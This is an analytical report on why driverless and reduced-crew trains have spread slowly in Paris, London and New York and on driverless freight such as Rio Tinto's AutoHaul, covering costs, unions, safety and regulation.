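Line 13 is the next to be converted. Siemens Mobility won the contract for the line's automatic control system in August 2025 (Siemens Mobility, 2025). The work includes a new control centre and equipment for 66 trains, according to Railway Pro's *Siemens Mobility to automate Paris Metro Line 13*. Line 13 splits into two branches and its trains have steel wheels, whereas lines 1 and 4 have no branches and use rubber tyres, so RATP can't simply repeat what it did on those lines.

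The new MF19 trains will start arriving in 2027 and will have drivers at first. In January 2024, the plan was to fit more platform doors in 2028 and finish the automation in 2032. Railway Gazette later gave a range from late 2032 to 2035, and RATP now lists completion in 2035. The end date has slipped by up to three years, and none of the new trains has arrived yet.

Xavier Piechaczyk, then the nominee to head RATP, told a parliamentary hearing that the MF19 programme would cost about €7 billion over ten years and renew half the metro's trains (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2026). That pays for trains on eight lines, of which only line 13 has a date for becoming driverless. If the other conversions are a guide, automating line 13 will cost several hundred million euros more.

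Lines 7 and 8 could be converted after that, though Trackopedia's description of them as already selected seems premature. In 2024 Jean Castex, then head of RATP, proposed that their planned modernisation go to GoA4 instead of GoA2. He cited their length, heavy use and ageing trains, and the difficulty of recruiting drivers. However, RATP's 2026 brochure shows it running only five driverless lines in Paris in 2035. Lines 1, 4, 13, 14 and 15 South would account for all five.

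Castex's last reason reverses the usual argument about labour, because an operator that can't hire enough drivers has a reason to automate, and its unions have fewer jobs to defend. RATP hired 4,990 permanent staff in 2023, compared with an average of 2,700 a year from 2017 to 2019, according to *Réponses de M. Xavier Piechaczyk* (Piechaczyk, 2026). Drivers were among its hiring priorities.

### When the whole network would be driverless

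RATP forecasts that eleven Paris metro lines will still have drivers in 2035, ten at GoA2 and one at GoA1. Line 1 became fully driverless in 2012 and line 4 in 2023, and line 13 should follow by 2035, a rate of one conversion every eleven or twelve years. At that rate, converting the remaining eleven lines would take until about 2160. If line 13 is ready in 2032 and RATP keeps up that slightly faster rate, it would finish in about 2140.

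These dates show that the replacement cycle cannot explain the pace in Paris, although they are too far off to be forecasts. If signalling lasts forty years and RATP removes the drivers from each line at its first signalling renewal after 2035, the whole network would be driverless by about 2075. RATP would have to convert a line every three or four years, roughly three times as often as it does now.

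Cost alone doesn't seem to rule out eleven more conversions. If they cost as much as lines 1 and 4 did, the total would be between €5 billion and €7 billion, including a lot of renewal work that the lines would need anyway. Paris is spending about as much on new trains over ten years.

The case for automating line 1 does not necessarily apply to the other lines. The standing plan for lines 7 and 8 was to renew them at GoA2, which keeps drivers, even though RATP should remove drivers at every renewal if automation always adds only 4% to the cost. This may be partly because the remaining lines have less to gain. Piechaczyk told the hearing that driving aids had already allowed RATP to run trains considerably more often without full automation. The transport authority chooses lines partly by ridership, and it started with the busiest.

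RATP is also under little pressure to go faster. The Paris metro does not open to competition until 2040, and before then no rival can offer to run a line more cheaply without drivers.

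## London: automatic driving since 1968, and a driver still in the cab

RATP, the Paris metro operator, has converted two lines to driverless trains on its own schedule. In London, Boris Johnson promised driverless trains as mayor in 2012 and demanded them as prime minister in 2020, but the Underground still has none.

### What the Victoria line automated

The Victoria line opened in September 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. Coils under the front of each train picked up coded signals from the rails. One rail carried a continuous safety code, and the train stopped automatically if it lost the code. The other carried commands that made the train start, stop or change speed.

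The driver, now called a train operator, opened and closed the doors and pressed two buttons at once to start the train. The operator also watched the track and took over when something failed. This level of automation, GoA2, was the highest any metro had achieved at the time.

*What is GoA?*, by the transport blogger CLondoner92 (2026), lists eight of the eleven Underground lines as now running at GoA2. Drivers still control the trains by hand on the Piccadilly, Bakerloo and Waterloo & City lines.

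The Elizabeth line, a separate cross-London railway that opened in 2022, also runs at GoA2 through its new central tunnels, which have platform doors and the other equipment that driverless trains need. The line keeps its drivers because its trains continue onto the main-line railway towards Heathrow, Reading and Shenfield, as FulhamSW6's *Driverless Tube Trains Ruled Out by TfL Commissioner* explains. A new line is therefore easy to automate fully only if its trains don't also run on other lines.

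### The Docklands Light Railway

The Docklands Light Railway (DLR) in east London has been driverless since 1987, and its trains have no cab. An attendant on board works the doors and can drive if necessary, which makes the railway GoA3.

The DLR is a poor guide for the Tube, although people who want a driverless Tube often cite it. Its platforms are straight and level with the trains, and its tunnels have walkways. It has no platform doors, and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, accepts this only because the railway is so old. Bull writes in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* that the regulator would require doors if the DLR were new.

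The DLR is also less crowded than the Underground. Hawkins (2020), in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, summarises a comparison by Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, in which the DLR's busiest stations had only 28% as many boardings as the Underground's. Even so, the DLR has moved part of the way back to having a driver at the busiest times. Attendants now work from the front control panel at those times, because crowding has made it riskier for them to work away from it.

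### The promise of driverless trains by 2022

In March 2012, while campaigning for re-election as mayor, Boris Johnson promised that the first driverless trains would run on the Underground within a decade. The Guardian (2012) pointed out that the Victoria, Central and Jubilee lines already had driverless trains in one sense. If he meant removing the driver from the cab, his deadline was March 2022.

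The promise had some basis in engineering plans. Six months earlier, London Underground had circulated *Deep Tube Railway* (Holland, 2011), an internal plan for its deep lines based on trains with no cab and no staff aboard from 2020. Holland called the plan idealised, and it was not official policy. In 2014 the mayor's infrastructure plan proposed GoA4 and platform doors for the Central and Piccadilly lines. TfL then expected its first new Piccadilly train in 2022, just in time for the deadline.

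The programme then ran short of money, according to TfL's own history of it, which CLondoner92 (2026) reproduces in *The Funding Challenges Preventing the Original Launch Dates for the New Tube*. The government began to phase out its capital grant to TfL in 2015. TfL ordered the Piccadilly trains from Siemens in November 2018 but deferred the signalling needed to run them automatically, and that signalling is still unfunded.

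In January 2016, a forecaster could have seen that there would be at most a few new trains by Johnson's 2022 deadline, with or without drivers. In that month's tender documents, TfL told companies bidding to build the trains to assume that the full service would be running on the Piccadilly line in April 2025, and on the other three lines between 2027 and 2032.

Johnson returned to the idea as prime minister in July 2020, when the pandemic had left TfL dependent on emergency grants. He said driverless trains should be a condition of the next grant. The condition the government imposed in June 2021 was much weaker. TfL had to make progress towards converting at least one line to GoA3, but only if there was a viable business case. It also had to help write business cases for the Waterloo & City line within 12 months and the Piccadilly line within 18.

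The deadline passed without any driverless Tube trains. That October Andy Byford, the head of TfL, told the London Assembly that pursuing the idea before the remaining lines had modern signalling would be "a folly". In November 2024 Johnson's successor as mayor, Sadiq Khan, announced the end of the work. CiTTi Magazine's *TfL's driverless train plans shelved* quotes him explaining that a study led by the Department for Transport had put the cost at billions of pounds per line. Khan was not neutral, since he had called the idea "madness" in 2018, but the department that led the study had been under Conservative ministers who wanted driverless trains.

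In May 2026 TfL said it had no plans for driverless trains on any line. It expected the first new Piccadilly trains to enter service between December 2026 and June 2027, with drivers operating them manually.

### The analysis that leaked in 2020

The most detailed public figures come from an analysis that TfL wrote in August 2020 for a review of its finances, which the government had commissioned from the accountancy firm KPMG. Aslef, the train drivers' union, obtained the analysis and publicised it in October, while TfL and the government were negotiating the next grant. The mayor opposed the funding condition and Aslef was defending its members' jobs, so TfL and Aslef both had reasons to welcome a high cost estimate.

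TfL estimated that converting the whole Underground would cost more than £7 billion in capital. After counting extra revenue and lower running costs, it expected a net cost of £5.6 billion, according to CiTTi Magazine. Conversion would therefore have recovered only about £1.4 billion, or 20p for every pound spent.

The total hides large differences between lines. The table combines Hawkins's summary with the passages that CiTTi Magazine quotes.

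| Line | Assumed date of conversion | TfL's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Waterloo & City | 2028, with new trains and signals | Loses money, but has high non-financial benefits; only four platforms and five trains |
| Piccadilly | 2032, with new trains and signals | Weaker case than the Victoria line |
| Bakerloo | 2036, with new trains and signals | One of the stronger cases |
| Central | 2040, with new trains and signals | One of the stronger cases |
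| Victoria | 2026, using existing trains | Helped by a small fleet, few platforms and high demand |
| District, Circle, Metropolitan, and Hammersmith & City | 2026, using existing trains | Very poor case |

No line would have covered the cost of conversion. The stronger cases were mostly those where the owner was going to replace the trains and signals anyway, as on line 1 in Paris. A mid-life retrofit also leaves fewer years to benefit from it. When Byford's staff visited Paris, their French counterparts told them they could not have justified the kind of retrofit ministers were proposing for London.

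TfL also found GoA2 much better value. Most of the gain from upgrading a line comes from automatic driving, which lets trains run closer together and does not require removing the driver. Removing the driver might even slow the service, because at many stations the train would have to wait for platform doors to open and close and for mechanical steps to slide across the gap and back. Passengers would benefit from the doors and the level boarding, but TfL could provide both and keep the driver.

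Johannson reports in *Why don't we have driverless trains on the Tube yet?* that Conservative supporters of driverless trains accused TfL of exaggerating the cost. They have some grounds for suspicion, because a spokesperson for Khan later spoke of "tens of billions of pounds", several times the leaked figure, though the larger figure may include work that the leaked one leaves out. But even if TfL's estimate were twice the true capital cost, conversion would still have lost about £2.1 billion.

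A better argument for conversion is that much of its value would not appear in TfL's accounts. Passengers would get safer platforms and faster recovery after disruption, and trains would be easier to run at night. A later study of GoA4 on the Underground, from April 2023, found no insurmountable technical barrier. CLondoner92 reports that the study also found that gradual conversion would have very high long-term economic value but make a net financial loss. So conversion could be worthwhile for London as a whole and still be unaffordable for TfL, which gets most of its income from fares.

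### Why a driverless Tube train would still need staff

The savings were small partly because TfL expected to keep an employee on every train. It wanted someone aboard to manage evacuations and to help at platforms where the gap is wide or the edge is curved. London's deep lines have a separate narrow tunnel for each track, with no walkway beside the train, and stations can be two kilometres apart, whereas Paris line 1 runs through shallow two-track tunnels and its stations are close together. If a train breaks down on one of London's deep lines and can't be moved, passengers have to leave through the end of the train and walk along the track.

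The attendant would need less training than a driver, so TfL could pay lower wages, but it would need a similar number of people, which removes most of the financial benefit. Tube drivers earned at least £55,000 in 2020, according to FulhamSW6's *Leaked Report Says Driverless Tube Trains Unviable*. If an attendant earned £45,000 (an illustrative figure), replacing a driver with an attendant would save £10,000 a year, whereas removing the post would save the whole £55,000. Johannson puts the expected cut in staff costs at 10% to 20%, but the cost of maintaining new safety equipment would offset it.

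TfL could avoid the problem by adding walkways and emergency exits. Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, said in 2022 that this would mean widening the tunnels, at "enormous scale and cost". Holland's cheaper 2011 plan was to make sure that passengers almost never had to walk through a tunnel. Staff elsewhere would drive a failed train by remote control. Passengers would get out onto the track only if their lives were in immediate danger or the train was physically cut off from the rest of the railway.

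Nobody has shown that unattended operation (GoA4) would work on the deep Tube. OnLondon's *London Underground* notes that no network like London's runs unattended. GoA4 may therefore not yet be technically feasible on the Tube, and counting the lag from Kobe's opening in 1981 would make London look slower than it has been.

The Glasgow Subway may be a closer test, because it also has narrow Victorian tunnels. CLondoner92 says the subway expects to begin unattended operation by late 2026, although officials have said staff will still be present.

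### The unions and the hope of ending strikes

Johnson's main argument in 2020 was about unions. "Let's not be the prisoners of the unions any more," he said at the site of the factory that would build the new Piccadilly trains. Aslef answered that driverless trains were "a politically-driven fantasy" (Batchelor, 2020, *Driverless Tube trains ‘would cost £7bn and still require onboard operator’*). Its London organiser, Finn Brennan, warned that forcing TfL to pay for them would bankrupt the Tube.

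Aslef also raised safety objections in its 2022 response to a consultation on unattended trains run by the regulator, ORR. It asked how staff would reach a train in trouble in a tunnel, and whether someone in a control room could rely on cameras with blind spots. It warned of cyber-attacks and of disabled passengers being left without help. But it accepted that unattended trains might be technically possible on parts of Britain's metros, "at a great cost".

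Accidents on the Jubilee line support both sides of the safety argument. In 2012 the automatic system cleared a train to leave while a child was trapped between the train and the platform, and the driver stopped it after seeing a hand. On Boxing Day 2023 four trains, all with operators in their cabs, hit a man who had fallen onto the track at Stratford. Leigh Day's *Coroner warns Transport Secretary and London Mayor* (2026) reports the coroner's finding that automatic operation had probably contributed to his death. A driver can notice a danger that the automatic system does not detect, but platform doors might have prevented both accidents.

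Removing drivers would not end strikes either. Strikes shut the whole DLR in November 2023 and September 2025, because it cannot run without attendants and control-room staff. Station staff can also close parts of the Underground by striking, since the law requires at least two trained employees at any underground station open to the public. With an attendant on every train, TfL would still need nearly as many people to turn up for work as it does now.

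The unions can disrupt the Tube, and Aslef would probably have fought conversion, but TfL never attempted it. Even if Aslef had agreed to everything in 2020, TfL would still have faced a net cost of £5.6 billion, with tunnels to widen and signals to pay for. The regulator published its guidance on unattended trains in July 2024, later than promised, but TfL had no line ready for approval.

The three lines without automatic driving are further evidence that money was the binding constraint. The Underground has had the technology since 1968, and upgrading these lines to GoA2 would keep a driver in every cab. TfL wants to make this upgrade on the Piccadilly line but is still seeking funding.

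## New York: an automatic train in 1962 and two-person crews today

New York put an automatic train into passenger service in January 1962, more than six years before London's Victoria line opened. Most of the city's subway trains now carry two workers, a train operator who drives and a conductor who works the doors. Money was the main obstacle to removing staff in London, but the union has played a much larger part in New York.

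### How the automatic train worked

The New York City Transit Authority showed the train to officials and reporters in October 1960, on 2,700 feet of track in Brooklyn. The trade magazine Railway Signaling and Communications described it the next month in *Subway Train Is Automatic* (1960). The timetable was a strip of 35 mm film with holes in it. Light shining through a hole onto a photoelectric cell started the train's next run.

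1. Trackside equipment sent a coded current through the rails. Receivers on the front car picked it up, and the train accelerated to 29 mph.
2. Near the next station, the train crossed an insulated joint onto rails carrying a different code, and slowed to 5 mph.
3. After a second joint the rails carried no code at all, so the brakes came on and stopped the train within five feet of its mark.
4. A wire loop between the rails then sent the signal to open the doors. A minute later the signal ended, the doors closed, and the train set off in the other direction.

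The train would also stop if it lost the code at any other point, as on the Victoria line. Other devices held the train at the terminal if they detected a broken rail or a brake fault.

The train had made 1,500 satisfactory test runs before the demonstration. The signalling and brake suppliers had spent between $250,000 and $300,000 on the project, and the authority $20,000 to $30,000. The authority's small share shows how much the suppliers wanted to open a market, but not how much it would cost to equip a whole line.

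Michael Quill, president of the Transport Workers Union (TWU), said the union would fight the train. The TWU represented 3,100 motormen, as New York then called its drivers, and about 5,000 conductors. Before the train carried any passengers, the authority's chairman, Charles Patterson, was already planning to keep a conductor or attendant aboard.

Patterson expected the service to start within six months, but it took about fourteen. Some of the problems were mundane. Feinman writes in *IRT Times Square-Grand Central Shuttle* that the engineers had to replace the first test cars because their brakes and batteries were unreliable. They had also positioned the insulated joints to suit the stopping distance of new brake shoes, but then found that worn-in shoes stopped the train in a shorter distance.

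### Two years on the 42nd Street Shuttle

The train went into service on 4 January 1962 on one track of the 42nd Street Shuttle, which links Times Square and Grand Central. A motorman rode on every trip in deference to the union, but he stayed out of the cab and did not drive. The train ran daily for more than two years and was reliable. Some passengers complained of rough stops, although tests found that it stopped no differently from a train with a driver. Feinman attributes the complaints to the squeal of the brake shoes.

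The shuttle automated more of the journey than the Victoria line later did, since nobody had to work the doors or press a start button. However, the published descriptions mention no equipment for detecting a person on the track, which is required for any grade above GoA2. Because a motorman was always aboard, the trial also never showed how the system would handle an emergency without one. It is therefore weak evidence that a subway could have run trains without staff aboard in 1962.

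On 21 April 1964, electrical equipment caught fire in a dispatcher's office at one end of the line. The fire destroyed a manually driven train on another track and badly damaged the automatic one. Investigators found no sign of arson or sabotage. The automatic system's trackside equipment was undamaged, so the authority could have kept it and equipped another train.

The authority chose not to rebuild the train. Its management had changed since 1959, and Feinman says only that the new managers were not interested. They never published what the train had cost. One likely reason for their lack of interest is that the train saved no driver's wages, since a motorman still rode aboard, and was expected to be slower. The engineers had calculated that a trip would take 95 seconds, against 85 with a driver. If so, the union affected the outcome without a strike, because keeping the motorman removed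 the main financial reason to rebuild.

### Why the dispute is now about conductors

The current argument is over one-person train operation, in which the driver also operates the doors and there is no conductor. Drivers on the London Underground already work this way. Every New York train would still have a driver, so the change is much smaller than the one Quill opposed.

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, already uses one-person crews on parts of the A, G, M and 5 services and on all the shuttles, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*. These trains have fewer than ten cars, according to Progressive Railroading's *Hochul vetoes two-person crew mandate for NYC subway trains* (2025). The 42nd Street Shuttle, which had a motorman with nothing to do in 1962, now runs with one worker.

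Streetsblog NYC's *The Price Is Wrong* (2022) cites an MTA report estimating that extending the practice could save $221 million a year. The Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, puts the saving at over $440 million. The subway has about 3,600 conductors, according to Politics NY's *NYC Transit boss Crichlow lambasts transit union-backed effort* (2026), so the higher estimate is over $120,000 per conductor. That is plausible only if nearly every conductor's post disappears and the saving includes benefits as well as wages.

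Both figures overstate the net gain, because drivers on long trains need cameras or other ways to see every door. But the MTA would not have to widen tunnels or put barriers along every platform, as London would for driverless trains. Good economic reasons therefore explain much less of the delay in New York than in London. If the MTA saved even $100 million a year, it could spend $1 billion on equipment and recover the money in ten years.

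### The contract clause, the bill and the veto

The TWU's contract with the MTA limits the use of single operators. John Chiarello, president of the union's New York branch, Local 100, says it "prohibits the further unilateral expansion of the practice" (quoted in Lassen (2025), *New York governor vetoes bill requiring two-person subway crews*). Because the clause bars only unilateral expansion, the MTA may remove more conductors if the union agrees, which gives the union something to bargain with. LaborPress' *Two Person Crews on NYC Trains are Going Nowhere* reports that the union negotiated the language decades ago and has used it repeatedly to keep conductors on trains.

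The clause matters more because the union can't lawfully strike. WNYC's *Transit workers vs. Gov. Kathy Hochul* explains that the state's Taylor Law bars most public-sector workers from striking. The union's power over crew sizes comes mainly from its contract and its influence on politicians.

In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on every subway train longer than a car or two. The Assembly voted for it 144 to 0 and the Senate 57 to 2. If it had become law, the MTA could not have run those trains without conductors, even under an agreement with the union.

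Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 19 December 2025. She wrote in her veto memo that it would cost up to $10 million a year, reduce service, and limit what the MTA could gain from modern trains and signals. That cost covers only returning conductors to the trains that already run without them. It is much lower than the estimated savings, which the MTA would have lost the chance to make.

The legislature had more than the two-thirds vote needed to override the governor's veto, but the Marron Institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor* reports that it did not try. The veto changed little in practice because, as Dieterle points out in *Why Can't New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?*, the contract still keeps two workers on most trains.

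The union's allies tried again in 2026 with a bill that, as Politics NY describes it, would protect conductors only on trains that still have them, which would avoid most of the $10 million cost in Hochul's memo. Demetrius Crichlow, the president of New York City Transit, objected that the bill would stop the MTA from extending single-person operation to more lines. Stark-Miller (2026) reported in *Subway staffing* that both houses had passed it by early June. Like its predecessor, it then needed the governor's signature.

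### Whether a conductor makes the train safer

The union's best example is the 2022 attack on an N train in Sunset Park, Brooklyn, when a gunman set off a smoke bomb and shot passengers. The conductor, Raven Haynes, calmly evacuated the train. Chiarello says this reduced panic and may have saved lives, according to NYC CLC's *TWU Local 100 President Appears on NY1*. A driver alone would have had to deal with the train, the control centre and the passengers at once. Someone has to do that work in a rare emergency, even if the conductor's routine job is easy to automate.

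Chiarello also argues that conductors keep trains moving. In TWU Local 100's *President Chiarello Appears on NY1 to Discuss the Hazards of OPTO*, he says that without them, passengers would keep blocking the doors and a train could spend ten minutes in a station. That seems exaggerated, since drivers in London and Paris operate the doors on very busy lines.

Opponents of the bill reply that two-person crews have no measurable safety benefit. Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question* finds little or no evidence of one in data from New York and comparable systems. The institute favours cutting the cost, but the union has responded with individual incidents and passengers' views, not accident rates of its own. Conductors could still have a small effect that the data do not clearly show, because attacks and evacuations are rare.

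Passengers seem to value the conductor. In a February 2026 poll of 1,517 riders, published in TWU's *Keep Conductors on New York City's Subway Trains* (2026), 87% supported a law requiring two-person crews with a conductor. Only 61% opposed moving to one-person crews, which is nearly the same question, so the wording probably influenced the answers. Only about half of those polled lived in New York City. Even so, a passenger who feels safer late at night with a conductor aboard gets a real benefit that accident statistics don't measure.

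### The count of more than 400 lines

The best-known evidence against the bill came from the Transit Costs Project at New York University's Marron Institute. After the bill passed, the project's researchers counted the crew on more than 400 subway and commuter rail lines in 36 cities, as described in the institute's *Transit Costs Project Questions Two-Person Crews on NYC Subways*. Fewer than 6.25% of the lines, or about 25, had two workers operating the train, and the rest had one or none.

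John Samuelsen, the TWU's international president, dismissed the study because "there's no subway system in the world like the NYC subway system". Alon Levy, a member of the research team, responded in Pedestrian Observations' *New York Isn't Special* (2025). New York's longest trains measure 183 metres, while Munich's suburban trains reach 201 metres. London has more standing passengers per square metre at rush hour than New York. Paris line 1, which has no drivers, has curves about as tight as New York's. Length, crowding and curved platforms matter in this comparison because they all make it harder for one person to watch the doors.

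The count therefore shows that a large, crowded metro can run with one worker per train, but it doesn't measure how safely those lines run. Researchers would need to compare accident rates on the same lines before and after the conductor was removed, and account for any cameras or platform doors installed at the same time. The count also isn't enough to estimate the cost of the change, because wages, station staffing and the cost of new equipment differ from city to city.

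The 6% figure is also less precise than it looks, because the lines are not independent. One city's decision about crews may cover a dozen of them, so the number of separate decisions may be closer to 36, the number of cities. The institute's list of countries includes China, Japan and much of western Europe but not India, Russia, Brazil or the United States. Reinvent Albany's *94% of World's Subways Operated by One Person* (2025) instead describes the sample as the world's 270 biggest lines and presents a share of lines as a share of subway systems.

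The researchers also campaigned on the issue. The Transit Costs Project signed the statement in Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill*, and later a letter opposing the 2026 bill, the Effective Transit Alliance's *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* (2026). Their campaigning is a reason to check which cities they chose, but it hardly affects their count of how many people work on a train, which anyone can verify.

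### The 2026 contract talks

The clause can change only by agreement, so the MTA's next opportunity to change it was the negotiation to replace the contract that expired on 15 May 2026. The union entered the talks wanting to keep two-person crews. It presented 35 demands at the opening session on 9 April, but the MTA declined to present its own, according to LaborPress' *TWU 100 Delivers Demands to Bosses in Kickoff to Contract Bargaining* (2026).

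By November the reported disputes had shifted to healthcare and absenteeism. According to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026), the MTA had asked workers to contribute 12% towards their healthcare instead of 2%, and it wanted to curb chronic absenteeism. Chiarello then reached a tentative deal that included raises of about 4% in each of two years and harsher penalties for absenteeism, but no increase in healthcare contributions. The reported terms include nothing about conductors.

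The branch's executive committee overwhelmingly rejected the deal on 20 November, mainly because of the absenteeism penalties. A historian of the branch told The Chief that this had never happened in its 92 years (*Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee*, 2026). Chiarello still put the deal to the larger executive board, which decides whether to recommend it to members. The Chief thought the board was unlikely to approve it and expected any new talks to wait until 2027.

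The delay favours the conductors because New York law keeps the terms of an expired public-sector contract, including the limit on single operators, in force until the two sides agree on a new one. The MTA also appears to have used its bargaining power on absenteeism and healthcare. It may have judged that the union would demand too much in return for giving up conductors, even with hundreds of millions of dollars a year at stake.

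### Section 13(c) and jobs that end with retirement

Even if the union agreed, federal law would still affect how quickly the savings arrived. Congress passed the Urban Mass Transportation Act in 1964, when cities were using public money to take over failing private transit companies. Unions feared that their members would lose jobs and bargaining rights in these takeovers. Section 13(c) of the act therefore makes worker protections a condition of federal transit grants.

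Before an agency receives a grant, the Department of Labor must certify that the agency has fair arrangements for any employees the project affects. The arrangements must preserve their rights under existing contracts, continue collective bargaining, and protect each employee from a worse position at work. They must also provide for retraining and give laid-off workers priority when the agency hires again.

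Section 13(c) allows dismissals but makes them expensive. A worker who loses a job because of a federally funded project can typically claim an allowance based on previous earnings for up to six years. If the MTA used a federal grant for new signals and dismissed conductors as a result, it could owe them allowances for years. When a conductor retires, the MTA owes no allowance and section 13(c) doesn't require it to hire a replacement, so it can eliminate the job without that expense.

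Section 13(c) favours gradual change, much like RATP's agreement with its Paris drivers, which offered them other work. But the section applies across the country, so it can't explain why New York still has conductors. Washington's metro, built largely with federal money, runs with one operator per train.

The Citizens Budget Commission's estimate already assumes a gradual change. The Marron Institute quotes the commission's president as saying that the saving of over $440 million would come as conductors retire or move to other jobs. If, for illustration, 180 of the 3,600 conductors (5%) left each year and the MTA replaced none of them, it would save about $22 million in the first year and reach the full amount after twenty years. Promoting conductors to drivers would shorten that, but even if an agreement were signed tomorrow, many trains would still have two workers well into the 2030s.

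## Freight and main-line railways: one driverless mining network and few others

Freight trains need no platform doors and carry no passengers who might have to walk out of a tunnel, so they avoid two of the main difficulties of automating the London Underground. An American power company was running coal trains without drivers in 1969, twelve years before Kobe opened its driverless metro. But nearly every freight train in the world still has a driver.

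### Coal trains in Ohio

American Electric Power built the Muskingum Electric Railroad to carry coal from a mine to one of its power plants nearby. It automated the line in 1968, and regular service began in February 1969, according to Wikipedia's *Muskingum Electric Railroad*. Robertson's *Electrified Railway Operates Unit-Coal Trains Automatically* reports that the railway carried at least 90,000 tons a week over 15 miles.

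Two trains worked the line, each with one electric locomotive and 15 hopper cars. At the mine, a train moved round a loop at a third of a mile per hour while the cars filled. It then ran to the power plant, unloaded, and came back with the locomotive pushing. *Wayside Controls Are Different* (Ryan, 1969) describes the control system as self-sequencing. Once both trains were in position and the cycle had started, each completed step triggered the next.

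The controls were this simple because the railway had one cargo, one destination and no other traffic, and its trains never left company property. It closed in January 2002, after the mine ran out of coal worth digging. Driverless freight was feasible by 1969, but only on a short private shuttle. Nobody automated a long-distance heavy freight network until 2018.

### Rio Tinto's budget and timetable

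The mining company Rio Tinto owns 1,700 km of track in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia. Its trains carry iron ore from 16 mines to four port terminals. A typical train is about 2.4 km long and weighs 28,000 tonnes. Controllers supervise the trains from Perth, 1,500 km away.

The company calls its driverless system AutoHaul. The table compares the plan in *Rio Tinto plans world-first driverless rail network* (2012) with the outcome.

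| | Plan of February 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless train | 2014 | Test run in October 2017, first loaded train in July 2018 |
| Completion | 2015 | December 2018 |
| Cost | $518 million | $940 million |

The final budget was 81% above the first one, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's robot train budget soars above $1bn* (the headline is in Australian dollars). The 2012 plan was Rio Tinto's second attempt. ZDNet's *Rio Tinto reboots robot trains for US$518m* describes an earlier $371 million scheme that was meant to produce driverless trains by 2011 or 2012. Rio Tinto suspended it in 2009 because the financial crisis had made extra capacity less urgent.

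The later delay had more to do with engineering. Andrew Harding, who ran the iron ore business, said in 2016 that the company had underestimated the mechanical work and was introducing software upgrades carefully, according to Engineering News' *World's biggest robots delay dims zeal to automate mine trains*. Jackson reports in Railway Gazette that the company had to fit new brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons in its workshops while the railway ran at full capacity. It also installed the new signalling over the old, with a switch in each cab so that drivers could use either.

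Six of the 57 trains never received the equipment because they had too few years of service left.

Australia's rail safety regulator approved driverless operation on 16 May 2018, according to Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues in *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, an article from Hitachi, whose rail business supplied the technology. Lido Costa, AutoHaul's principal engineer, called getting that approval one of the project's biggest challenges. Independent assessors in four countries had to sign off the system's safety, he said in National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

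The first loaded train ran without a driver eight weeks after the approval, and 51 of the 57 trains were running driverless by February 2019. This quick rollout suggests that approval was the last thing holding up deployment. But the system was broadly complete only in mid-2017, so waiting for approval explains less than a year of a three-year delay. Rio Tinto also used that time to run trains automatically with drivers aboard.

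### How the trains manage without a driver

Train drivers in the Pilbara could do little about a car on the line, because a loaded train can weigh 37,000 tonnes and needs at least 700 metres to stop. Hughes (2022), a Rio Tinto engineer, reported in the presentation *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* that drivers who tried to avoid a collision rarely succeeded.

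The company concentrated on the public level crossings, where it could expect people and vehicles. Lasers scan the road between the barriers. If something stays there too long, the system shortens the stretch of track the approaching train may use, and the train brakes to stop before the crossing. Controllers check the road by camera and let the train continue once it is clear.

In one case a truck lingered on a crossing and the train stopped about 55 metres away. The lasers have trouble with dust, wildlife, sunlight and reflections from the barriers. Hughes acknowledges that they also can't prevent a collision if a vehicle drives onto the crossing just as the train arrives.

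AutoHaul has much less obstacle detection away from the crossings. Yusuf and colleagues list the events that stop a train automatically: alarms from trackside fault detectors, critical equipment failures, obstructions at crossings, and collisions. After a collision, a controller reviews the video and decides whether the train can continue. In 2022 Hughes still listed cameras that recognise a person on the track as a future improvement. Rio Tinto could start running driverless trains without them because few people go near most of its track.

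Detectors beside the line have taken over some of the driver's other work. If a detector finds equipment dragging along the track, the train stops. If it finds an overheating bearing, the train slows to 40 km/h until it reaches the next stopping place. Some former drivers now work in response teams, which travel to a stranded train, make small repairs, and restart it or drive it by hand. Drivers still operate trains in the ports and coastal yards.

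Recovering a broken-down train on the AutoHaul network can be dangerous, because people have to approach it on foot while other trains are moving with nobody in the cab. In May 2024 a driverless train hit the disabled train it had come to recover, according to Trains' *Autonomous ore train involved in collision in Australia* (2024). The impact derailed 22 wagons, Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* reports. The Mining and Energy Union says six workers were at the site, and that AutoHaul had disabled the first train by applying too much power. The union is in dispute with the company over staffing and training, so its account of the cause needs confirmation.

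### Why automation suited Rio Tinto

Drivers' wages were probably a small part of the business case. An analyst quoted by Engineering News put rail costs at about $2 per tonne of ore, or $660 million a year for 330 million tonnes. If drivers accounted for a fifth of that (an illustrative share) and automation halved their wage bill, as Credit Suisse had estimated it eventually could, Rio Tinto would save $66 million a year and need about fourteen years to recover $940 million.

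The extra capacity was worth more. Each train had been losing two hours a day to driver changes, so 57 trains lost 114 hours, the daily running time of nearly five trains. Briginshaw reports in *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation* that Rio Tinto expected its annual capacity to rise from 340 million to 360 million tonnes. If, again as an illustration, each extra tonne earned $20 more than it cost to produce, the company would gain $400 million a year and recover its investment in less than two and a half years.

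That gain matters only when the railway limits output. In 2019 problems at some mines held production to 320–330 million tonnes, so the extra capacity was of little immediate use. Other benefits did not depend on volume. Rio Tinto says automation has eliminated almost 1.5 million km a year of road journeys to take drivers to and from trains. On one 25-minute section, automation also cut the variation in running times from five minutes either way, depending on the driver, to 30 seconds.

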